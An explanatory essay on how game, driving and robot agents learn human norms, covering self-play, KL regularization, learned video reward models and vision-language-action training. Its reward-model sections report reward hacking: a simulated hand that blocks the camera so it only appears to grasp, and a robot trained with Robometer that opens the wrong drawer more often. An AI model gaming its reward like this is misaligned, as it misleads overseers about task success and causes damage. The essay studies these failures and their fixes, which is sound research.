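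In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. It has no such guarantee in games where players need each other's help. Suppose two allied units can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports it. Either unit can take either role, but the support order must match the attack exactly. Once most players have settled on one arrangement, anyone who tries the other fails, so self-play sticks with whichever became common first. If a game had ten independent choices like this, with two equally likely options each, two training runs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten. Human players have also settled on conventions, and an agent can't tell which ones from the rules alone.

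### Keeping an agent close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a search method that looks for good moves but applies a KL penalty, like the one in the corridor example, for departing from a policy that imitates people. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and played much better. A related search in chess predicted 54.3% of the moves of players rated around 1900, compared with 53.2% for imitation alone.

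Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added this penalty to self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. During its search, the agent draws a penalty strength for each player from a range, to represent differences in how closely players follow human habits. It chooses its own move with a weak penalty, so in effect it searches for a strong reply to human-like play.

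The team tested two versions, trained with different penalty ranges, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Each agent played 50 games, and the ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 1 |
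| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of strengths | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to play well against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the order of the top three agents is uncertain, but DORA's deficit against Diplodocus is too large to attribute to chance. DORA's 13% is still close to an equal share, so its foreign conventions made it mediocre among people but not helpless. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. However, Diplomacy players routinely turn on their allies, and an agent that stays close to human play presumably learns when to do that too, so the experts' preference doesn't mean Diplodocus is kind.

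Another agent, DNVI, began with networks trained on human games, but its moves became less human as it continued with ordinary self-play. It scored 15% in a mixed group of AI agents, compared with 28 and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes the same precaution in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the reference policy remains a fixed imitation of people throughout training. An agent that picked up human conventions from video could lose them in the same way as DNVI if its developers later trained it mostly among copies of itself.

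### Driving without human drivers

The strongest evidence that agents can do without human data comes from driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple in which up to 150 road users share a town. One neural network controls all of them, from trucks to pedestrians, and each has its own destination. The network trained without any recordings of human drivers. It completed 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine.

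The resulting policy beat the previous best systems on three benchmarks, although some of those systems had trained on a benchmark's own data. It scored 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA, 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation-trained method and 0.72 for recorded human driving. A policy that never moved scored 0.50 on the same test, so the useful range of scores is narrower than it looks.

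GIGAFLOW's policy also drove an average of 3 million kilometers between incidents, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometers. However, the policy was driving among copies of itself, the condition in which DORA also excelled. On the three benchmarks, simple rule-based programs controlled the other vehicles, so none of these tests shows how the policy would drive among people who react to it.

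The reward had nine terms, and several of them contain road norms.

| Term | What it rewards or penalizes | Norm it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching waypoints and the destination | None |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with a larger penalty at speed | Don't hit anyone |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | Keep to the road |
| Comfort | Harsh acceleration, braking or turning | Drive smoothly |
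| Lane | Following the lane's direction and staying near its center | Drive on the correct side |
| Velocity | Moving forward at more than a crawl | Keep traffic moving |
| Reverse | Driving backward | Avoid reversing |
| Stop line | Crossing the line at a red light | Obey red lights |
| Time step | A tiny cost for each moment, except when stationary | Wait patiently |

The developers varied most of the weights at random, so some simulated drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic.

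The agents learned to take turns, although none of the reward terms was for doing so. They merged alternately where two lanes became one, got through crowded roundabouts and junctions without lights, and cleared gridlock. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million training steps, counted across all agents, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only those on the right got through, and after 100 billion all of them got through. Taking turns benefits every driver here, because a crash is bad for both parties and each agent sometimes needs to merge.

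People supplied the convention for which side of the road to drive on, through the map and the lane term in the reward. The map gave a direction for each lane, and the agents learned to follow it because the reward favored it. The developers mirrored some of the training maps, so a fixed rule such as "keep right" would not have worked.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic". But in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) consider its nine individually tuned terms laborious and brittle. They reduced the reward to +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained one policy by pure self-play and others with a KL penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human driving.

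Training with 30 minutes of recordings reduced the share of scenes with a collision in which the policy was at fault from 2.1% to 0.7%. The test used 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded human movements. A separate analysis found that collisions were also milder with human data. The change in speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the pure self-play policy's collisions, compared with 2.0% for a policy trained with human data.

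The policies trained with human data also kept longer following distances, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. They took 6.4 seconds on average to complete a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for pure self-play. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so an agent with no other guidance hurries, while most people are content to arrive on time. However, the policies trained with human data left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%.

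This suggests that a little human data can partly replace GIGAFLOW's extra reward terms, which deal with some of the same problems, though the two methods were not compared directly. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that policies trained only to maximize reward can become unpredictable to people. *TerraZero* (2026) raises the opposite concern about an earlier method like Cornelisse's, that staying close to recordings stops self-play from exploring better behavior.

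### Which norms come back

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) partly reproduced GIGAFLOW on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested whether their policy followed specific traffic rules. The policy was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and did much worse on CARLA, so its failure to follow a rule doesn't prove that self-play could never learn it.

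| Norm | Did the reward address it? | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Don't collide at junctions | Yes | No collisions in 63 tests |
| Turn from the correct lane | Not directly | Did so in 127 of 128 tests |
| Give way to the main road at a stop line | No | The side-road car gave way in 41% of tests |
| Stop at red lights | Yes | Sometimes used the oncoming lane to get around the line |
| Let a waiting pedestrian cross | No | Stopped in 39% of 64 tests |
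| Give way to a pedestrian already crossing | No | Did so in 85% of tests |

At junctions, the cars followed one kind of norm but not another. They always worked out who should go first, which served both of them, but they ignored the convention that Estonian drivers use to decide. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one of the 63 tests. Ignoring the convention works as long as every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

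Without human data, agents can still develop norms that benefit everyone involved, but they need a human source for arbitrary conventions. That source can be a map or a reward term instead of a recording of human behavior.

The hardest norms to account for are those that protect someone with no power over the agent. A driver who maximizes reward gives way if

$$p\,K > c$$

where *p* is the chance of a collision if the driver keeps going, *K* is the penalty for it and *c* is the cost of waiting. A pedestrian's safety enters this calculation only through *K*, which the designers choose. GIGAFLOW's collision term covers pedestrians explicitly. It depends on the agent's own speed and not on who gets hurt, so hitting a child costs a truck no more than hitting another truck at the same speed.

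The 85% figure may not count against this, even though Sisask and colleagues included no reward for how the policy treats pedestrians. The policy isn't told which objects are pedestrians, so it may have treated them as small, slow vehicles, which it had learned to avoid hitting. In 71% of the tests it gave way by passing behind the pedestrian, which avoids a collision with little delay, and it stopped in only 14%.

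The 39% figure for waiting pedestrians is harder to explain, since someone standing at the curb is in no immediate danger. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths across the road and didn't react to traffic, so the policy may have learned that a person at the curb is about to step out. We can't say how far 39% falls below the rate for human drivers, because the researchers didn't measure how often drivers in Tartu stop.

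GIGAFLOW's network also controlled pedestrians during training. This could teach it how pedestrians move, but each agent maximized only its own reward, so the training gave the network no incentive to protect pedestrians when it was driving.

The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Self-play can teach an agent not to harm a weaker party if harming that party lowers the agent's reward, or if the agent can't tell that party apart from one whose harm would lower it. A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would involve harm that doesn't affect the agent's reward, such as soaking a cyclist by driving through a puddle. Some human drivers slow down for the cyclist, so an agent trained on recordings of human driving would have at least a few examples to copy.

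### How close this comes to a test without human content

DORA and GIGAFLOW used no human language or demonstrations, which is most of what the Cosmos Institute's proposed test requires. DORA comes closer to meeting the test because its reward was just the game's score, although people invented the game. GIGAFLOW's designers chose the nine terms in its reward and supplied the road layouts and traffic lights.

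Neither project tested how readily post-training would align such an agent, which is the second half of the proposal. GIGAFLOW has something similar, since its developers can make a trained driver more careful about red lights by changing one input, without retraining. But this works only for the preferences they varied during training, which did not include any about puddles.

Both agents also received a structured description of their world. GIGAFLOW's policy gets lists of positions and speeds, and *Pictura* (2026) points out that few, if any, car sensors could supply these. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to images from the driver's viewpoint, so the gap between training inputs and real sensor data is narrowing.

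Unlike both of these agents, a text-light agent trained on real video would have seen many people. If it imitated them, it could learn conventions that DORA had no way to discover. But it would also need many more conventions, because homes and workplaces have far more unwritten rules than a board game or a road.

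## Reward functions learned from videos of people

GIGAFLOW's designers wrote its reward by hand, which would be much harder for housework than for driving. Instead, a model trained on videos of people could score each attempt as a robot finds its own movements by trial and error. Developers would not have to translate human hand movements into gripper movements, because the score would depend on what happens to the object, such as a towel or a drawer. A person would specify the task and the model would only have to assess whether the robot did it, which would avoid some of the ambiguity in inferring people's goals from their behavior.

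### From clips to scores

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network called DVD to recognize whether two clips show the same task. Most of the clips showed people and a few showed robots. To set a task, someone supplies a clip of, say, a person closing a drawer. The reward for the robot's attempt is then

$$R = P(\text{same task} \mid \text{robot clip},\ \text{human clip})$$

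DVD doesn't need separate data on the movements in its training clips, but someone has to label each clip by task. If they give the same label to gentle and violent ways of closing a drawer, the network learns to ignore the difference.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, replaced the example clip with a picture of the desired result. Their method, VIP, learns from first-person video of people, with no captions or task labels. Training takes a stretch of video, treats its last frame as the goal, and arranges the features so that the distance to that frame reflects how many steps remain. If φ(*o*) are the features of the current picture and φ(*g*) those of the goal, the reward for each step is the reduction in distance:

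$$R_t = \|\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\|_2 - \|\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\|_2$$

The team recorded about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks on a real robot and trained a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to movements with a higher reward. In ten trials each, this weighting raised success from 20% to 90% at folding a towel and from 10% to 60% at placing a melon, compared with plain imitation using the same features. R3M, a competing model trained on the same human video plus written descriptions of it, scored 0% on both, so estimating progress on a short task evidently doesn't require text.

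The third method does draw on text. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a vision-language model receives the frames of a video in shuffled order and estimates how complete the task is in each. The frames are shuffled because a model that received them in order could simply raise its score with each frame. GVL gave useful scores on more than 300 real tasks without any robot training, and users could add human videos as examples.

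### Reward models in 2026

The number of these methods has grown, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), covers 114 of them. Two of the best-tested recent methods fine-tune a vision-language model on robot recordings.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 45,072 examples graded from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). Public robot recordings show mostly successes, so the team created failures by changing the instructions or cutting successful videos short. For example, they might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. On 2,831 human-checked examples, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

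*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward function on over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, including many failures. It is hard to say how far a failed attempt got, so the reward function also learns from pairs of recordings by predicting which one shows the task done better.

Both teams used their models as rewards for reinforcement learning on real robots. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, by reward source.

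| Task | Before | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | RoboReward | Robometer | A person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey | 5% | 10% | 50% | – | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 45% | 80% | – | 90% |
| One-stage task | 20% | – | 55% | 85% | – |
| Two-stage task | 20% | – | 20% | 70% | – |

These rewards help robots finish tasks, but they are much worse at detecting when something goes wrong. The survey team tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score for detecting lost progress, but it caught only 24% of the losses. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf. The team plotted the scores of nine evaluators for this video. Five scores dropped when the shelf fell, but two ended up higher than before.

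### The knocked-over glass

Suppose a robot has to put a sponge in the sink and a glass stands in the way. If we add up VIP's rewards over the whole attempt, every distance except the first and last cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_t = \|\phi(o_0)-\phi(g)\|_2 - \|\phi(o_T)-\phi(g)\|_2$$

The total therefore depends only on how the scene looks at the start and the end. Suppose the distance starts at 10 and the goal picture shows just the sponge in the sink.

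| Route | Distance to goal | Rewards | Total | Total with later steps discounted by 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the glass | 10, 8, 5, 2, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Through the glass | 10, 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 10 | 9.5 |

Both routes score full progress, but with discounting, which most reinforcement learning uses, the robot scores higher by knocking the glass over. A wider goal picture that includes the upright glass might not change this. If the fallen glass leaves a final distance of 0.5, the direct route still scores 5 + 0.9 × 4.5 ≈ 9.1.

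Real reward models make similar mistakes even when the instruction mentions the hazard. For *Position*, a paper arguing for more data on bad robot behavior, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) filmed a robot that was supposed to put a lid on the table "without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, and all three reward models they tested, including GVL, kept raising their scores. They also compared the models with human ratings of other robot videos. The models put pairs of attempts in the same order as people did 72 to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time for using tools, compared with 50% for guessing.

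Such damage is common. Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, collected about 2,300 recordings of real robots and found a collision, spill or other harmful event in 33% of them. They propose a score that counts it:

$$s = B - H - R - u$$

*B* is 5 for a finished task and up to 4 for partial progress. *H* is 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, *R* is up to 1 for repeated tries, and *u* is 1 if the robot ends in a state it can't recover from. If breaking the glass counts as severe harm, a robot that finishes the task but breaks the glass gets 3, and one that stops halfway to avoid breaking it gets 2. The weights can be changed for other uses, but someone has to decide how much a broken glass should count against a clean sink.

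How a robot acts is harder to score. Robometer's developers note that it can't detect contact forces until they have a visible effect, so a robot that grips someone's arm too tightly could get full marks. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) rates safety separately from progress, using signs such as abnormal contact and sudden changes in the scene. Those signs would probably flag the glass, but not a robot that neatly threw away someone's letters without asking. RoboGrade's score has the same gap because it assumes the task was acceptable. Its developers say that acceptability needs a separate assessment.

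### Robots that exploit the score

A learned reward is only an estimate of success, and training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

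Learned visual rewards have similar weaknesses. In the VIP paper's simulated kitchen tests, letting a planner try more candidate movements per step raised its success rate with VIP's reward to 44%. The success rate fell with rewards based on several other sets of visual features, because the stronger planner was better at finding movements that scored well without doing the task.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a kind of exploitation that is easy to miss because success rises at the same time. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. They also ran the trained policies on a real robot, with 120 trials per row.

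| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's own record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back before scoring | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The KL formula from the corridor example explains the result. Let *p(c)* be the share of attempts that end in outcome *c*, *r* the reward, and λ the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. As the penalty begins to loosen,

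$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\lambda)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

so any outcome that scores above average becomes more common. Before training, most attempts opened neither drawer, and the average score was 0.32. Opening the right drawer scored 0.64 and opening the wrong one 0.61, so both grew at nearly the same rate. The usual accuracy check misses this. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but only because most failures were attempts that got nowhere. Against wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%.

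A robot that finishes the task but knocks over a glass on the way to the sink likewise scores far above one that never reaches the sponge, so training would make both outcomes, the finished task and the fallen glass, more common.

### What the fixes achieve

Most proposed fixes give the reward model, or the robot, better examples.

| Fix | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
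| Failures made from successful recordings | Average error of the smaller RoboReward model | 1.45 points | 0.85 points |
| Real failures | Robometer's agreement with the true ranking of attempts (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Training the robot on the attempts with the best RoboGrade scores, not on all successes | Simulated attempts that caused harm | 40% | 32% |

Artificial examples of failure have limits. Some methods play a successful video backward to represent lost progress, but according to the survey, a real failure such as dropping an object doesn't look like a success in reverse. The benefit of cleaner training examples also shrank to 2 points with four times as much data.

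Tian and colleagues gave GVL examples of bad behavior in three forms. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved GVL's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved agreement by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

Luo and colleagues fixed the drawer reward without any new data. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to where it had started, then scored the new pictures with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. But this would make the glass problem worse, because the simulator would stand the glass up again before Robometer scored the pictures. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, which would protect the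 glass. That failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, help only if the models make different mistakes. RoboReward gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 across all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's would give 0.78 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.56 overall, so training would still favor the wrong drawer.

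Human correction works better but takes more work. Rewards given by people beat RoboReward's in both of its robot tests, but in the drawer experiment a person would have had to label 5,040 attempts for every training run. Luo and colleagues suggest labeling only 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, then checking whether the reward model scores any bad outcome above the attempts that outcome could replace. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It works only for bad outcomes that someone thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. People can also miss harm, as RoboGrade's raters sometimes did when the harm was brief and they were comparing two videos.

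### Where text comes back in

DVD and VIP learn to score robot behavior without captions or other written descriptions. GVL, RoboReward and Robometer start from vision-language models, which reintroduces the value prior from human text. A robot trained with one of these three could learn all its movements from sensor data and still be influenced by human writing through the reward.

So far, developers make little use of that influence. RoboReward's five grades describe how complete the result is, so the underlying model's knowledge of cruelty or property has no obvious way to affect the score. Asking about harm directly has limited benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of eleven models at predicting RoboGrade's scores, but it correctly classified only 34% of clips with severe harm, compared with over 93% of harmless ones. Its training on text about accidents presumably taught it that breaking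 things is bad, so its weakness is probably in recognizing what happens in a video.

It is also unclear how much of these models' skill comes from text. Replacing Robometer's vision-language model with a network trained mostly from scratch on the same recordings reduced its agreement with the true ranking from 0.64 to 0.01. But the replacement was about an eighth of the size and lacked the original's training on pictures as well as its training on text.

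A reward learned from video alone can also reflect how a robot acts, if it measures how typical the robot's behavior looks and not just how close it is to the goal. The survey by Liang and colleagues lists VIPER, which rewards a robot when video of its behavior matches the predictions of a model trained on expert videos. Such a reward would penalize knocking over a glass, because experts rarely do. It would also penalize stopping work to help someone who had collapsed, unless the experts in the videos did the same.

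## Adding text through captions, instructions and joint training

When a vision-language model scores a robot's attempts, human text influences the robot through those scores. Text can also enter the video or robot model itself, because people want to tell it what to show or do. Developers can caption the training videos, write instructions for the robot, mix text into its training data or attach a language model afterward. Each method teaches the model something about words, but for the model to have a text value prior, the judgments in human writing would also have to influence how it acts.

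### What captions contain

In a video clip, a man picks up a bag from a park bench and leaves. One annotator captions the clip "a man takes a bag from a bench". Another, who saw the owner go off to buy coffee before the clip began, writes "a man steals a bag". The first caption names objects and a movement visible in the clip. The second also implies that the bag belonged to someone else, that the man meant to keep it and that he did wrong.

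A model can learn from the first caption what taking looks like. The second could teach it to group this clip with other thefts that involve quite different movements, such as riding off on someone's bicycle. The model would be unlikely to learn that category from silent video. But the caption doesn't explain why taking the bag was wrong. People learn that from everything else they hear and read about stealing, most of which a model trained only on captions never receives.

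*Video2Commonsense* (2020) notes that captions describe visible objects, backgrounds and actions, so it treats people's intentions as a separate kind of description. *Synopses of Movie Narratives* (2022) counted words about mental states in four collections of video with text. Film synopses had the most. ActivityNet Captions, which describes ordinary user-uploaded videos, had the fewest, with about 27 emotion-related words per 1,000 and fewer than four about motivation or intention. The emotion figure may be too high because the word list was so long, with 11,387 entries. Nobody appears to have published a similar count of moral words such as "steals" or "unfair".

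Developers now often have a vision-language model write the captions, and the prompt determines how much interpretation they contain. In *VIBE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser (2025) asked such a model to describe people at three levels of interpretation. In their example, the lowest-level description mentions a woman's raised eyebrows and pursed lips, and the highest states that she was furious. A developer could get more captions like "a man steals a bag" by asking for them. But the footage given to the captioning model doesn't show the owner leaving, so the model would have to guess, and it would wrongly describe some people collecting their own bags as thieves.

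### How a generator uses a caption

A video generator passes the caption through a text encoder, usually a network pretrained on written text. The encoder gives "steals" features similar to those of "robs", so the generator can handle words that never appeared in its training captions. This brings in some knowledge from human writing, but the generator uses it only to produce a video that fits the caption. Training rewards a match whether the caption describes a theft or a kindness, so if the caption is "a man steals a bag", a video of him returning it counts as an error.

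Most generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described a way to strengthen the caption's influence. Developers delete some captions at random during training, so that the network learns to estimate the noise both with and without one. When they generate a video, they exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

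Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy video, *c* is the caption, ∅ is an empty caption, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. At *w* = 1 the generator uses the caption as it learned to, and a larger *w* gives the caption more influence. The probability of producing a video *x* is then roughly

$$\hat p(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose a generator trains on 1,000 clips of people taking bags from benches. Fifty have captions with "steals", and the person looks furtive in 30 of them. The other 950 have captions with "takes", and the person looks furtive in 70. Raising the guidance weight *w* from 1 to 3 exaggerates this difference. The share of generated clips that show a furtive person rises from 60% to 99.6% for "steals" and falls from 7% to 4% for "takes".

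Developers can also steer away from a caption by making *w* negative. At *w* = −1 with "steals", only 0.8% of the videos would show a furtive person. But all 1,000 training clips show someone taking a bag, so the generator would still show a person taking one, but looking relaxed. If the video controlled a robot, as in UniPi, the robot would still take the bag, because the generator learned only what theft looks like.

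### Instructions and written rules

A robot policy usually receives text as an instruction that gives the user's goal, and it may not learn to use even that. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that a demonstration contains many pairs of pictures and movements but only one instruction. If the policy can infer the task from the scene, it can reduce its training error while ignoring the instruction. It might then pick up a bag after being told to leave it alone, because people picked up bags in the demonstrations.

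Robots controlled by language models can also receive general rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognize when an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some situations come from hospital injury reports and others from photographs that an image generator edited to add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. People labeled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions or actions in the test set. On the text-only injury scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

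The team then told Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as an adversary that treats good as bad and bad as good. Its agreement with people across the whole benchmark fell from 83.6% to 33.6%. Adding 64 written rules to this prompt, including "I should respect the privacy and property of others", raised agreement to 65.1%. Neither the adversarial instruction nor the rules would affect a robot that can't read. The rules also help only if the robot can connect them to what it sees. To apply the rule about property to the bag, for example, it has to recognize that the bag has an owner.

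### Attaching a language model to V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues added language to V-JEPA 2 after its video training. They used a small network, called a projector, to convert the encoder's video features into input for a language model. They first trained the projector on image captions, then the whole system on questions about images, and finally on video captions and questions.

The V-JEPA 2 paper compared encoders by attaching each one, frozen, to the same 7-billion-parameter language model and training that model on the same 18 million pairs of text with images or video. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 on seven video question-answering benchmarks, compared with 49.1 and 48.1 for two image encoders that had learned from captions. The encoders had trained on different data, and many of the questions were about motion and the order of events, which favors a video encoder. Still, an encoder evidently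 doesn't need captions to produce features that a language model can use. With 88.5 million pairs and a slightly larger language model, V-JEPA 2's average rose to 59.5, ahead of 56.7 for the best earlier system of that size.

If someone showed this system the clip of the bench and asked whether people should take other people's bags, its language model would presumably answer no. The planner that moves V-JEPA 2's robot arm uses the video encoder without the language model, so adding the language model would not make the arm less likely to take the bag.

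Text can affect the encoder somewhat if training is allowed to adjust it. When Assran and colleagues allowed this, the average in the 18-million-pair comparison rose from 52.3 to 54.4. A planner built on the adjusted encoder might measure distances between scenes slightly more as people do, much as V-JEPA 2 did after Garcia and Isik fine-tuned it on people's judgments of similarity.

### What robot training does to language knowledge

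Vision-language-action models learn in the opposite order, from text first and robot data afterward. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Actions as Language* that this often damages the model's reasoning and its understanding of pictures and instructions, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Motor commands are very different from the internet data the model first learned from, so training on them changes many parameters it used for other things.

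The usual remedy is joint training, in which the model keeps practicing on text and pictures while it learns to act:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong movements, the second penalizes wrong words, and μ sets the balance between them. If μ is zero, nothing in the training objective protects the language knowledge. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* says joint training is effective against forgetting but expensive for customers, who have to collect and store extra data whenever they adapt the robot to a new task. If a warehouse skips joint training, its robot could get worse at understanding warnings while it gets better at lifting boxes.

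Hancock and colleagues avoided the need for extra data by writing the movements out in ordinary language. The training data then resembled what the model already knew, so they needed to change very little of the model, which prevented the forgetting.

A model can keep its ability to judge safety after some robot-related training. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained further on reasoning about physical scenes, did about as well on the ASIMOV safety benchmark as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Gemini Robotics-ER answers in words, so this result doesn't show whether a model that learns to output movements would keep that ability.

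Even less is known about refusals. A chatbot can explain why it won't help, but a policy that outputs only movements can refuse only by staying still or doing something else. Its training demonstrations contain few refusals, because operators normally carry out the instruction. Behavior cloning on such data teaches a disposition to comply, which is not the one people usually hope a model will get from human writing. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a model's refusals before and after it learned to control a robot.

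Google's recent systems partly avoid the problem by separating planning from motor control. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that watches video, plans the steps of a task and hands each step to a separate policy that moves the robot. Google DeepMind built the planning model on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Because this model doesn't have to learn motor commands, it is less likely to forget what it learned from text. But the policy that moves the robot might still carry out a harmless instruction, such as fetching a cup, in a dangerous way.

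### Applying written norms to what a camera shows

Language models could judge robot conduct from written summaries before they could from video. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 written summaries of scenarios from earlier studies, such as a robot knocking a box off a table. In two of three studies, its ratings correlated strongly with people's, at 0.82 and 0.83. When given frames from the original videos instead, it agreed with people less and described only about half of the scenes correctly.

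Newer models still had this weakness a year later. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images with physical limits that a robot must respect. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. On video, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude, with a smaller drop for Gemini. The videos showed different incidents, so part of the gap may be because those incidents were harder to judge.

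Social norms are harder for models to judge than injuries. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos. For each question, a model picks the best of five actions and the best of five reasons for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the best action is to get to dry ground first and help from there. The table gives the share of questions for which the model got both answers right.

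| Model | Question only | With a written description | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |
| People | – | – | 92.4% |

Always giving the same answer would score 25.3%. The scores in the first column are low partly because the team removed questions that models could answer without the video.

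GPT-4o did much better with video than with a description, the opposite of what Wachowiak and colleagues found. The source of the text may explain the difference. In the 2024 study, researchers who knew what each scene was about wrote the summaries. In EgoNormia, Gemini 1.5 Flash generated the descriptions, presumably without any indication of which details would matter. Captions have the same weakness, since an annotator who doesn't know that the bag has an owner has no reason to mention the woman walking away from the bench.

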